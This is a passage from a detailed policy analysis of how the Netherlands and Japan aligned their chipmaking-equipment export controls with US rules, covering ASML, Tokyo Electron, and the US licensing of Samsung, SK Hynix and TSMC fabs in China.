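The 1.50 nm limit mattered commercially because it let ASML keep selling the NXT:1980Di, its least advanced immersion model, to any Chinese fab. Bits&Chips (2023) gives that model's overlay as 1.6 nm or less, a tenth of a nanometre above the limit. Schreinemacher had told parliament that the selection was "surgical", to avoid needless disruption, and leaving out the 1980Di was a large part of that in practice.

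The Dutch government was also lenient about timing, allowing ASML to ship the newer machines to China until the end of 2023. A Bloomberg story carried by AJOT, a freight journal, described a secret 2023 agreement that gave ASML's customers outside China priority for immersion machines until the restrictions took full effect. When demand elsewhere weakened and ASML turned to China, the Dutch government permitted more shipments. If the story is right, the government had accepted the American aim but was unwilling to make ASML give up much revenue for it in a bad year.

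### The US rule of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered the 1980Di in its own rules, announced on 17 October 2023 and in force a month later. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) put two groups of immersion machines on the US control list. The first group has an overlay of 1.50 nm or less, the same limit the Dutch used. The second has an overlay between 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm and includes the NXT:1970i and 1980i. BIS set the de minimis threshold for the second group at zero if the machine was going to a fab that made or developed advanced chips.

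The 25% threshold had left the Commerce Department without a legal way to stop the EUV sale. BIS now changed the threshold, but only for the machines that the Dutch order had left out, and it exempted countries that put the machine on their own control list. The Dutch government could therefore regain control over exports of the older machines by restricting them itself.

The immediate commercial effect was limited. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, told analysts that the 1980 was "off limits for a handful of fabs" and that most Chinese customers still needed no licence. The political effect in the Netherlands was greater. Less than four months after the government had published a carefully drawn list without these models, a Dutch company needed Washington's permission to send a Dutch machine to some of its customers. Sterling reports that members of parliament asked what this meant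 for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled to keep up with two licensing systems.

### The shipments cancelled at the end of 2023

In late 2023, the Dutch government partly withdrew a licence covering two of ASML's newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and 2100i. ASML announced the decision on 1 January 2024 and said it affected a small number of customers in China.

A day later, Bloomberg reported a much larger American role. US officials had asked ASML directly to halt some scheduled deliveries immediately, and ASML cancelled them a few weeks before the Dutch restrictions took full effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Pushed Netherlands to Stop ASML China-Bound Chip Machines* (2024). The Star's *US pushes chipmaker to block sales to China* (2024) adds that Sullivan had first called the Dutch government, whose officials told the Americans to take the matter up with ASML.

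Both accounts can be true. The Dutch minister made the legal decision to withdraw the licence. Article 5 of the 2023 order allows this if the licence was based on false information, if the exporter broke its terms, or if national foreign and security policy justifies it. Nobody has suggested that ASML lied or broke the terms, so the minister probably relied on the third ground. But if ASML cancelled any delivery before the withdrawal, it gave up lawful business because a foreign government asked. Neither account gives the exact order of events.

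Dutch officials told Sullivan to settle the matter with ASML, which suggests that their government was not determined to guard its authority over the company's exports. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility for a cancellation that would anger Beijing. The machines mattered less, since ASML could not have shipped them after December anyway.

### The Dutch takeover of September 2024

The Dutch government used the American exception ten months after the US rule came into force. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 2 september* (2024) added machines with an overlay between 1.50 nm and 2.40 nm to the Dutch control list from 7 September. The order used American wording in the relevant passages, according to Sterling, and came out a day after the Commerce Department had updated its own rules. From then on, ASML applied to The Hague instead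 of Washington for licenses to export the 1970i and 1980i. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML cited the US exception by its section number and called the new requirement "a technical change".

Reinette Klever, by then the trade minister, gave a different reason. In the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she said she had acted for security because technological advances had made exports of these machines riskier. This was plausible, since SMIC had by then made advanced chips with multipatterning. However, the fabs of most concern had already needed a US licence for these machines since November 2023, so the main change for them was which government decided on the licence.

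For other buyers, the Dutch rule was wider than the American one. The American zero threshold applied only to machines for advanced chipmaking, whereas the Dutch requirement covers every destination outside the EU, including Chinese fabs that make older chips. Klever stressed that the government would judge each application separately and that this was "not an export ban". Her ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. The Dutch controls were therefore about as broad as the American ones, or broader, but the Dutch government could still grant licences that BIS would have refused. It is hard to tell how often it has done so, because it does not discuss individual cases.

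China's commerce ministry ignored the distinction and accused the United States of coercing other countries to tighten their controls, Bits&Chips reported.

### Measuring tools and EU law in 2025

BIS issued its broad equipment rule on 2 December 2024 and exempted the Netherlands. Six weeks later Klever extended the Dutch list again, with effect from 1 April 2025. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) has several entries that make most sense as controls on multipatterning:

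- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or less on patterned wafers, if they use certain light or electron-beam technologies;
- certain systems that measure alignment to within 0.5 nm;
- software that optimises the patterns on DUV masks;
- equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more.

A fab that exposes a layer three or four times has to measure the alignment after each pass, or it will find the errors only in finished chips. Faster machines also matter because repeated exposures take more machine time. ASML sells measuring and inspection systems and mask software as well as lithography machines, so the extension affected several of its products. The order also covered more kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment, which other Dutch companies make.

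In explaining the order, Klever cited the latest technological insights and did not mention the American rule, but the timing suggests a connection. Rhodium Group had read the US exemptions as conditional on further Dutch and Japanese controls, and the January order fits that reading. The gap between American and Dutch action had also shrunk, from ten months for the older immersion machines to four for these tools.

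In November 2025 the newer immersion machines moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list, so every member state now requires a licence to export them. The entries for the 1970i and 1980i and for the measuring tools remained national, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) shows. The Netherlands had therefore gained wider European backing for the limit it set in June 2023, but not for the one it took over from the United States.

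### What ASML said

ASML's formal statements hardly changed over these years. After the understanding of January 2023, it said it could not yet judge the effects and would talk to the authorities so that they "properly assessed" the impact on the global supply chain. In a statement that Che quoted in the South China Morning Post that September, it said "we are able to ship these systems until the end of the year". In its *Statement regarding US government's export control regulations announcement* (2023), ASML said it was "fully committed to comply with all applicable laws and regulations", and it repeated the phrase when it lost part of its licence in January 2024. In nearly every statement, it also assured investors that its financial outlook was unchanged.

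ASML does not argue in any of these statements that the controls are unwise. It depends on two governments for its licences, so it had little to gain from saying so in a press release, and much of its lobbying would have happened in private. Its chief executives spoke somewhat more freely. Fouquet's forecast about 7, 5 and 3 nm chips, made two days before the Dutch government tightened its rules, implied that restrictions on machines would slow Chinese chipmakers without stopping them. But he also said that the resulting chips would make no economic sense, which is roughly what the controls were meant to achieve.

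### Did the Netherlands choose these controls?

Dutch ministers presented each measure as their own decision on national security. Critics at home argue that the government has given in to pressure from Washington, even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. According to IO+, they point out that American companies keep getting exemptions and that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A more sympathetic version of their view is that the Dutch government adopted controls so that it, rather than BIS, would decide on ASML's exports. That explanation should apply mainly where the United States could have restricted those exports on its own.

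| Dutch decision | Could the US have stopped the sales under its own rules? |
|---|---|
| EUV machine, 2019 | No, because its American content was below 25% |
| Newer immersion machines, September 2023 | Probably not under the rules then in force, but BIS could lower the threshold |
| Partial withdrawal of a licence, late 2023 | Probably not, since the zero threshold did not cover these models |
| 1970i and 1980i, September 2024 | Yes, for advanced fabs, and it was already requiring licences |
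| Measuring tools and software, April 2025 | Only by ending or narrowing the Dutch exemption |

The Dutch government's wish to keep control explains its actions in September 2024 very well. The US rule described exactly what the government had to do to get the decision back, and the government did it, using some of the same wording. This wish also explains April 2025 reasonably well, but not 2019, when Washington had tried to find a legal way to block the sale and failed. Reuters did not report that the Commerce Department was considering a lower threshold until November 2019, after the licence had lapsed. The 2019 EUV decision looks more like a concession to an important ally, perhaps combined with real concern about the contents of the intelligence report.

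The case that the Dutch government chose freely rests mostly on what it refused or delayed. It kept the 1980i off its control list in 2023 and let ASML ship the newer machines until December. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, it also backed away from a handshake agreement to limit maintenance of machines in China, two senior Biden administration officials told Fortune (2025). A government that was only following American instructions would not have done these things. In June 2026 the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, still argued that export control works best when countries cooperate "out of conviction", according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026).

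Yet each of the main restrictions followed an American request or rule. The best evidence of what the Dutch government would have done on its own is the 2018 licence, which allowed the sale of an EUV machine. The government's view may well have changed as Chinese chipmakers advanced, and by 2023 it had developed a security argument that does not depend on American wishes. But Washington largely decided which machines were considered for restriction and when. The Dutch government had more say over where the limits lay, how soon they applied and who got a licence.

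The Netherlands also has more freedom to tighten the controls than to relax them. It can add machines to its own list at any time, but if it removed the 1970i and 1980i, the American zero threshold would apply again and ASML would again have to ask Washington about sales to its most advanced Chinese customers. The newer machines are on the EU list, which the Netherlands cannot change alone. It can therefore relax the controls mainly by granting individual licences, and granting too many would give BIS a reason to write another rule.

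## Parallel but unequal rules: Tokyo Electron and Japan

Japan joined the Netherlands in the January 2023 understanding, and its new controls took effect that July, about six weeks before the Dutch ones. Gaps between Japanese and American rules have a more direct commercial effect than gaps between Dutch and American rules, because Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of machine as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, while ASML has no real American competitor in lithography.

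### The 23 items and the licences

Under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) can require licences for goods and technology that might threaten international peace and security. A cabinet order names broad classes of goods, and a ministerial ordinance gives the technical details. Chipmaking equipment was already one of the classes, so METI only had to amend the ordinance. It proposed the change on 31 March 2023, issued it on 23 May and brought it into force on 23 July. *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023) counts 33 controlled categories of such equipment after the change, up from 10.

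METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023) lists the 23 additions. Eleven are for depositing thin films, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Five concern EUV production, including the coater/developers that Tokyo Electron builds for use with EUV machines. That entry had little effect on the company's sales in China, because fabs there had no EUV machines from ASML to pair them with. The list does not include coater/developers for older lithography.

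Other entries cover equipment that Chinese fabs do want. One covers machines that etch holes in insulating material less than 100 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide, if the machines also meet other technical conditions. Makers of flash memory, which stores data in stacked layers, need such holes to connect the layers.

Japan's immersion lithography entry uses the same resolution formula as the Dutch rules but has no overlay limit, so it covers every immersion machine. Japan therefore controlled older immersion models more than a year before the Netherlands added the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The entry affected Nikon, the only company besides ASML that sells immersion machines, but not Canon, which makes none.

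Exporters need a METI licence for these items whatever the destination, but the procedure depends on the country. For 42 countries and territories, they can get a bulk licence that covers many shipments. These are the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement other than Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore, according to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023) by CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises exporters on security controls. For the other 160 or so countries, including China, METI normally examines each sale. Nakagawa and colleagues describe an exception, a "specific" bulk licence for repeated sales to one customer with whom the exporter has an ongoing business relationship.

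An application for an individual licence can include the contract, drawings of the plant and the buyer's end-use certificate, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. A company that ships without a licence risks a fine of up to 1 billion yen or five times the value of the goods, whichever is higher, and an export ban of up to three years. Exporters unsure whether they need a licence commonly consult METI informally first, which lets the ministry discourage a sale without refusing it.

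### Why the rule does not name China

In METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did not intend to "follow suit with the United States" and had no particular country in mind. He added that the measure was "not an export ban", since METI would permit a sale that carried no risk of military use. In its written explanation, the ministry was slightly more open about foreign influence, saying that it had taken account of recent export controls in "countries concerned", which it did not name.

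CISTEC was puzzled that METI presented the rule as Japan's own. Its formal comment on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023), pointed out that a government advisory committee had recommended joint action with like-minded countries and caution about national measures. CISTEC suspected that the real aim was to deter countries that use advanced weapons to challenge the international order. It thought ministers were stressing Japan's independence because Washington had acted first and alone.

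Japan also had practical reasons for a neutral rule. It fitted into an ordinance built around Wassenaar's lists, and METI hoped to get the same items adopted there. It also let Nishimura describe the measure as consistent with international rules, which would have been harder if it had singled out one country. The neutral wording did little at first to avoid Chinese anger, and China's foreign ministry protested within days. The division between countries that qualify for general bulk licences and those that do not had made the likely target fairly obvious.

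### Four points of comparison

Japan's list was not obviously weaker than the American one. In April 2023, CISTEC compared Japan's 11 deposition entries with 3B090, the entry BIS had created for deposition equipment the previous October. One Japanese entry covered at least 95% of the American one, and the other ten covered machines that 3B090 did not mention. The American list has since grown to more than three dozen tools. The larger difference is that BIS also requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it is going to an advanced Chinese fab, even an ordinary cleaning machine. Japan also has a catch-all rule for unlisted goods, but CISTEC wrote in 2023 that for older chips it basically applied only if METI notified the exporter.

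The United States also lists specific buyers, which Japan did not do for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Japan already had lists of foreign organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction and to the war in Ukraine, so CISTEC saw no legal obstacle to another. Although it is an exporters' body, CISTEC asked for one. It argued that exporters could not easily tell whether a Chinese fab's chips would end up in military systems, and that Chinese law restricted what customers could disclose. A company that turned a buyer away because of an American list might also get into trouble in China. With a Japanese list, it would at least have its own government's support.

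The American rule on "US persons" applies to citizens and permanent residents abroad, whereas Japanese law does not restrict Japanese citizens who live abroad and work in the industry there, according to Hogan Lovells. Japanese law does cover specially designed parts for the 23 items and technology for using them, so Tokyo Electron may need a licence to send a spare part or a manual from Japan. A Japanese engineer living in China can still repair an unlisted machine there without a licence. According to Fortune (2024), Tokyo Electron could still repair restricted machines already in China that year, but American companies could not.

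The two countries also start from different assumptions when they review applications. BIS generally presumes it will refuse applications for Chinese-owned advanced fabs, but reviews those for fabs owned by companies from friendly countries case by case. METI announced no such presumption and asks whether there is a risk of military use. The published test does not specify how much proof METI requires, and its strictness depends on that.

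American licensing has not always been strict either. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it presumed denial only for equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a House Select Committee on the CCP investigation of the five largest toolmakers, reports that one unnamed company submitted 196 license applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and returned or had not decided the rest. The approved sales were probably for older chips.

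### One fab, two suppliers

To see how these differences combine, suppose YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, wants a general-purpose etching machine, which is not on Japan's list, and a deep-hole one, which is. An American company and Tokyo Electron each offer both machines and would ship them from their home countries. Tokyo Electron's machines contain too little controlled American content to fall under US jurisdiction.

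| Starting date | American maker, either machine | Tokyo Electron, general-purpose machine | Tokyo Electron, deep-hole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Generally no licence | No licence | No licence |
| October 2022 | US licence if the fab makes flash memory with 128 or more layers | No licence | No licence |
| December 2022, when YMTC joined the Entity List | US licence, whatever the fab makes | No licence | No licence |
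| July 2023 | US licence | No licence | Japanese licence |
| December 2024, when BIS issued its equipment rule | US licence | No licence, because BIS exempted Japan | Japanese licence only |

Tokyo Electron had an advantage of about nine months with the deep-hole machine. After that, both companies needed permission, though from governments with different standards. Tokyo Electron's advantage with the general-purpose machine never ended. YMTC needs both machines to make its chips, so controlling only the more advanced one can still hold YMTC back, but the order for the general-purpose machine goes to Tokyo Electron by default.

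This is partial alignment, in which a government pursues the same aim as the United States but under a narrower rule, leaving its companies with business that American companies must give up. The rule does not have to be narrower at every point, as Japan's long list of deposition equipment shows. The Dutch controls also fit this definition, but few American companies lose orders as a result because of ASML's position in lithography.

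### What Tokyo Electron did

Tokyo Electron followed Japanese law and kept selling whatever that law allowed. Nishimura said in March 2023 that companies expected the rules to have a limited effect, and in December Fortune (2023) reported that Tokyo Electron had found the effect smaller than expected. Chinese fabs were buying so much older equipment that China's share of the company's sales had nearly doubled in a year.

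Some of that equipment went to buyers on American lists. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated that Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion worth in 2024 to organisations that were "restricted" at the time of sale, while the three American toolmakers together sold them $786 million worth. The committee defined "restricted" broadly, including companies on a Pentagon list and an investment blacklist, neither of which imposes an export licence requirement. It did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and each company told the committee that it complied with the rules or had adequate procedures for doing so.

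Tokyo Electron and ASML showed some signs of restraint after BIS listed more Chinese fabs in December 2024. In the first months of 2025, their sales to restricted buyers were below the 2024 level but above that of 2022. The committee could not tell whether the companies had changed their policy or only postponed deliveries. Weak demand may also explain the decline. Fortune (2025) reported that Tokyo Electron cut its earnings forecast that summer after customers cancelled expected orders and Chinese demand slowed, and that its shares fell 18%.

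Tokyo Electron's plans since then rely more on AI than on China. In June 2025 the chief executive, Toshiki Kawai, dismissed fears about Chinese competitors and said the company's technology was advancing faster than theirs, partly because of its close work with contract chipmakers, Bloomberg's *Tokyo Electron Shrugs Off Fears of Chinese Rivals Catching Up* (2025) reported. In December the head of finance, Hiroshi Kawamoto, predicted equipment for advanced chips would reach nearly 40% of sales by fiscal 2026. That would offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025).

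The company's budgets fit this forecast. For the year to March 2026, it planned to spend 300 billion yen on research and 240 billion on buildings and equipment, according to Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2025 earnings summary*. A year later, it raised research spending to 330 billion yen and cut capital spending to 190 billion. Quartr's *Tokyo Electron (8035) Q4 2026 earnings summary* also reports that the company forecast record sales of 1,570 billion yen and an operating profit of 431 billion for the half-year from April 2026. With that outlook, Tokyo Electron could probably survive tighter controls on China, but it has no commercial reason to ask for them.

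### The American complaint and the Japanese reply

American toolmakers accuse foreign competitors of backfilling, or selling a customer what another supplier is forbidden to sell. In January 2024 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chip industry's main lobby group, asked BIS to bring allied countries under equally broad controls. Asia Business Daily's *US Equipment Industry Demands Equal Regulation for Allies* reported that South Korean observers thought the request was really aimed at Japan. That August the analyst Paul Triolo called US toolmakers the "biggest losers" of the chip controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *American Toolmakers Viewed as 'Biggest Losers' in US-China Chip War* (2024). California Democrats warned the same month that another round of rules could send American companies into a "death spiral", ThePrint reported.

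The best evidence for the complaint comes from the House committee. Between 2022 and 2024, the American companies' sales to buyers that were restricted at the time fell by 56%, while those of Tokyo Electron and ASML more than tripled. One example is PXW, a fab in Huawei's network of chip plants, which went on the Entity List in December 2022. In the years the committee studied, PXW was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of Tokyo Electron and ASML, but not of any of the American companies.

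These figures do not show how many orders moved. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for coater/developers, which Applied Materials does not make, so some of Tokyo Electron's sales to restricted fabs took nothing from its largest American competitor. American companies also found other customers in China. Lam's revenue from organisations that the United States had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $3.7 billion in 2024, mostly because it sold more to fabs that Washington had not yet listed. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that Chinese revenue at the three American companies grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though its 2024 figure was an estimate. The three companies probably lost particular customers and a share of a growing market because of the controls, but they continued to sell in China.

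CISTEC had answered the complaint in April 2023, before most of these sales. It argued that Washington had caused the problem by announcing drastic rules without first agreeing on them with its allies. American companies then came to see themselves as victims, as if Japanese and Dutch companies were taking their market. Japanese exporters also had costs, since they had to work out, often with American lawyers' help, whether complicated US rules covered their products. CISTEC wanted allies to agree on common controls in advance and announce them together, and it wanted the United States to exempt those allies from the foreign direct product rule, as it had done in its controls on Russia.

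This explains how the gap arose better than why it lasted. BIS exempted Japan from its equipment rule in December 2024, but allied controls on buyers and servicing remained narrower than American ones. CISTEC itself had asked for a list of buyers, so the exporters' lobby was not the only obstacle. Publishing a list of Chinese companies would also have stopped the government from claiming that its controls were not aimed at any country.

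### Later additions and the demands of 2026

Japan has mostly continued to add items to its export controls. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) describes amendments, in force since 28 May 2025, that extended controls to more goods and technologies to keep critical and emerging technology out of military use. METI cited international cooperation and Japan's responsibility as a country that holds such technology. Further items and changes to bulk licensing followed on 14 February 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025).

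Japan has been quieter about restricting sales to particular buyers and repairs. By late 2025 the House committee credited Japan with some restrictions on specified tools for particular end users, but found that no ally had barred all tools and services to the fabs on American lists. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes "often discreet" Japanese and Dutch steps to limit supplies and servicing for advanced Chinese fabs. Both governments acted partly because of American pressure, and both were trying to minimize Chinese retaliation. Japan's reliance on informal consultation suits this approach, but makes it hard for Washington, or for Tokyo Electron's American competitors, to see how much Japan is restricting.

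The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would leave less room for discretion. It aims to narrow the differences between American, Japanese and Dutch controls, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026). Hamamoto, who runs a Japanese consultancy, writes that Japan would have 240 days under the House version, or 150 under the Senate's, to adopt equivalent controls before its toolmakers could no longer ship to China. The bill would cover both Tokyo Electron and Canon, which Japan's 2023 immersion entry had not affected. To comply, Japan would probably have to publicly name the Chinese fabs that its companies may not supply or service. It would do so during a wider dispute with China, which placed export controls on 40 Japanese companies in June 2026, according to ABC News' *China imposes export controls on 40 Japanese entities*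 (2026).

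## Exemptions: Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, unlike ASML and Tokyo Electron, deal with the controls as buyers as well as sellers, because their fabs in China need a steady supply of American machines, parts and software. The October 2022 rules apply to a fab based on its location and products, so they cover a Korean-owned memory fab in Xi'an as well as a Chinese-owned one. Foreign owners got a more lenient case-by-case review, but some of the world's largest memory plants would still have needed permission for each new machine. BIS has spared them that since 2022, first with one-year authorisations, then with an open-ended status and now with annual licences.

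### The four plants

Samsung's fab in Xi'an makes NAND, the main type of flash memory, for phones and data-centre storage drives. NAND chips with more layers hold more data, so layer count is the usual measure of how advanced they are. Xi'an makes about 40% of Samsung's NAND, according to a Korean account of a Reuters investigation (권, 2026). TrendForce (2026) estimates that China accounted for 30–35% in 2025. Either share is too large for Samsung to replace quickly.

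SK Hynix has two fabs in China. The one in Wuxi makes 30–40% of the company's DRAM, according to 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 美, 중국 진출 기업에 경계령...삼성·SK도 영향권*. The Dalian fab makes NAND. SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy it from Intel for $9 billion and took control shortly before the US introduced the rules, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Dalian is the only NAND plant of Solidigm, SK Hynix's Californian subsidiary that took over Intel's storage business. The Chinese company that owns the fab kept Intel's name, so US documents from 2025 still call it "Intel Semiconductor (Dalian)".

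TSMC depends much less on its Nanjing fab than Samsung and SK Hynix do on their plants in China. The fab makes 16 nm and older chips and contributed about 2.4% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to heise's *Fab in China*.

The 2022 rules treated a fab as advanced if it made NAND with at least 128 layers, DRAM at 18 nm or below, or the newer type of processor chip at 16/14 nm or below. All four plants met at least one of these criteria.

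### From one year to an open-ended status

SK Hynix announced on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS released the rules, that it could bring equipment into its Chinese fabs for a year without separate licences. Samsung and TSMC obtained similar authorisations. BIS did not publish the terms, and the authorisations would expire without any further decision by BIS.

One-year authorisations are short for an industry in which a company may order a machine months ahead and use it for a decade, but they do not easily explain Samsung's caution in Xi'an. TrendForce notes that Samsung largely held back on major investment there from 2020 to 2023. That restraint therefore began more than two years before the controls.

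In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said Washington would probably cap the level of technology the Korean companies could reach in China. In October 2023 BIS expanded the validated end user (VEU) status that both companies already held, which was more generous than extending their exemptions for another year. VEU status allows a named factory to receive listed controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. TSMC obtained it for its Nanjing plant in May 2024.

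An ordinary export licence covers a supplier's sale, so Lam Research would apply to ship an etching machine to Xi'an, and Applied Materials would apply separately to ship a deposition machine. Under VEU status, BIS approves the factory and a list of goods once, and any supplier can then ship those goods there. The list varies by factory. In 2025 BIS described the expanded version of VEU status as covering most American goods, software and technology for making chips. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, adds that SK Hynix could in effect use this version indefinitely.

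The plants could not get EUV machines at any point. A VEU listing removes only the American licence requirement, and exporting an EUV machine to China also requires a Dutch licence. The only such licence ASML is known to have received lapsed unused in 2019. In 2021, US officials also opposed SK Hynix's plan to install EUV machines in Wuxi. Xi'an, Dalian and Nanjing lost little, because neither NAND production nor a 16 nm foundry line needs EUV. Wuxi was more affected because it makes DRAM, and the newest kinds of DRAM use EUV. Korean newspapers reported in early 2024 that SK Hynix planned to keep Wuxi competitive by sending half-finished wafers to South Korea for the EUV steps and then back to China, which is slower and more expensive than doing all the work in one place.

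### The end of VEU status

VEU status had no end date, but the committee that decides on Entity List entries could revoke a factory's status at any time. TSMC had warned investors of this in its annual report. On 29 August 2025, BIS announced that the committee had revoked the status of the Samsung and SK Hynix plants. TSMC's Nanjing plant lost its status a few days later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) set an effective date of 31 December, 120 days after publication. BIS cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, which let it make the change without prior notice or public comment. It estimated that suppliers would have to file another 1,000 licence applications a year. It put the extra work at 495 hours, or about half an hour per application, which covers filling in the form but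 excludes the weeks a fab might wait for an answer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It called the status a "Biden-era loophole" and objected that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. BIS intended to grant licenses for operating the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology.

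Jie (2025) reports in *South Korea's Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* that South Korean observers feared disruptions to production. China's commerce ministry called the US decision "driven by selfishness". TSMC's shares hardly moved, which is unsurprising because little of its revenue came from Nanjing.

### The annual licences for 2026

On 30 December 2025, just before the deadline, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Samsung and SK Hynix had replacement annual licences to bring chipmaking equipment into their Chinese plants in 2026 (*US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*, The Star, 2025). Two days later TSMC confirmed its own licence, which it said let suppliers ship controlled American goods to Nanjing "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Jin and Lee, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports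 to China*, 2025).

VEU status had offered the same thing, so the companies avoided most of the paperwork that BIS had predicted. But the new licences limit quantities as well as types of goods, according to AsiaOne. The companies now have to estimate a year's needs in advance, and if a plant uses up its allowance of a part before the year ends, it may have to ask BIS for more.

| Permission | What suppliers could ship without separate licences | Main limits | How it could end |
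|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation, October 2022 | Equipment for existing Chinese fabs | One year; no EUV | By expiring, if BIS did nothing |
| VEU status, from October 2023 (TSMC from May 2024) | Most American goods, software and technology for chipmaking | Listed goods only; no EUV | By committee decision, without prior notice; in 2025 BIS allowed 120 days |
| Annual licence, 2026 | Certain equipment and technology | Fixed quantities; no EUV; stated policy against expansion and upgrades | By expiring each year, or earlier, since BIS can suspend or revoke any licence without notice |

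The companies therefore again hold permissions that lapse unless BIS acts, as they did in 2022. But BIS now has a published policy against letting the plants expand or modernise.

### The conditions on American subsidies

All three companies have accepted another limit on their growth in China in return for subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which funds chip plants in the United States. In late 2024 the Commerce Department awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion, Samsung up to about $4.7 billion and SK Hynix up to $458 million. For ten years, a company that takes such an award may not materially expand its production of advanced chips in China.

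The department's final rule of September 2023 sets the threshold for growth at 5% of a fab's capacity, or 10% for fabs making older chips. The department can demand the whole award back from a company that breaks the agreement. However, only growth from added physical space counts toward the threshold, such as a new cleanroom, the dust-free hall that holds the machines. A company can put better machines in an existing hall if export controls allow it.

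The subsidy condition is narrower than BIS's policy. It restricts the number of wafers a plant can process but places few limits on what the company makes on them. BIS said in August 2025 that it would restrict both.

### Upgrades under a policy against upgrades

On 21 October 2026, fourteen months after BIS announced that policy, Reuters reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were converting their Chinese plants to more advanced NAND. It cited four people familiar with the plans.

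Samsung completed its investment in converting its Xi'an plant from 128 to 236 layers on 30 March 2026, and by May had begun building cleanrooms for 286-layer chips, according to TrendForce (2026). 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report, gives a target of 5,000 wafers a month by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. SK Hynix planned to upgrade its Dalian plant from 192 layers to 240 or more.

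Samsung told Reuters it was working closely with Washington, and SK Hynix said it was installing equipment in Dalian in agreement with the US government, according to Коммерсантъ's *Reuters* (2026). Samsung also said it was obeying US export rules and was not expanding capacity or building a new fab.

Samsung's denial depends on how one measures capacity. If each layer holds the same amount of data, a 286-layer wafer stores about 21% more than a 236-layer one, and moving from 192 to 240 layers adds 25%. Samsung can therefore sell considerably more memory without processing more wafers. It may even process fewer, because taller stacks spend longer in the deposition and etching machines. This is not an expansion under the subsidy rules, which measure capacity in wafers. But it is clearly an upgrade, and BIS had said it did not intend to license upgrades.

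Reuters could not establish how much of the necessary equipment Washington had approved, and neither BIS nor the companies publish the licences.

SK Hynix reportedly has approval to make chips of up to 240 layers in Dalian. If so, BIS set a limit above the plant's current level, either under Biden or since, and the company can upgrade up to it, much as Estevez had suggested in 2023. That would explain a conversion to exactly 240 layers, but not to "240 or more". SK Hynix may also ask Washington to let it develop chips of over 300 layers there. No similar limit for Xi'an is public, and Samsung's 286-layer plan is well above the Dalian limit.

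Samsung may also have imported much of what it needed before the rules changed. TrendForce's *Samsung's Xi'an Plant Set to Upgrade to 286-Layer NAND* (2025) described the plan in February 2025, when VEU status still let Samsung import American machines freely. The two Korean companies invested 1.5 trillion won, about $1 billion, in their Chinese plants that year, according to TechNode's *Samsung and SK Hynix accelerate expansion in China* (2026). Machines bought in 2025 could account for most of the 236-layer conversion, which Samsung finished three months after the status ended. They are less likely to cover the 286-layer lines, since Samsung was still building the cleanrooms in May 2026 and plans to increase output there until the end of 2027.

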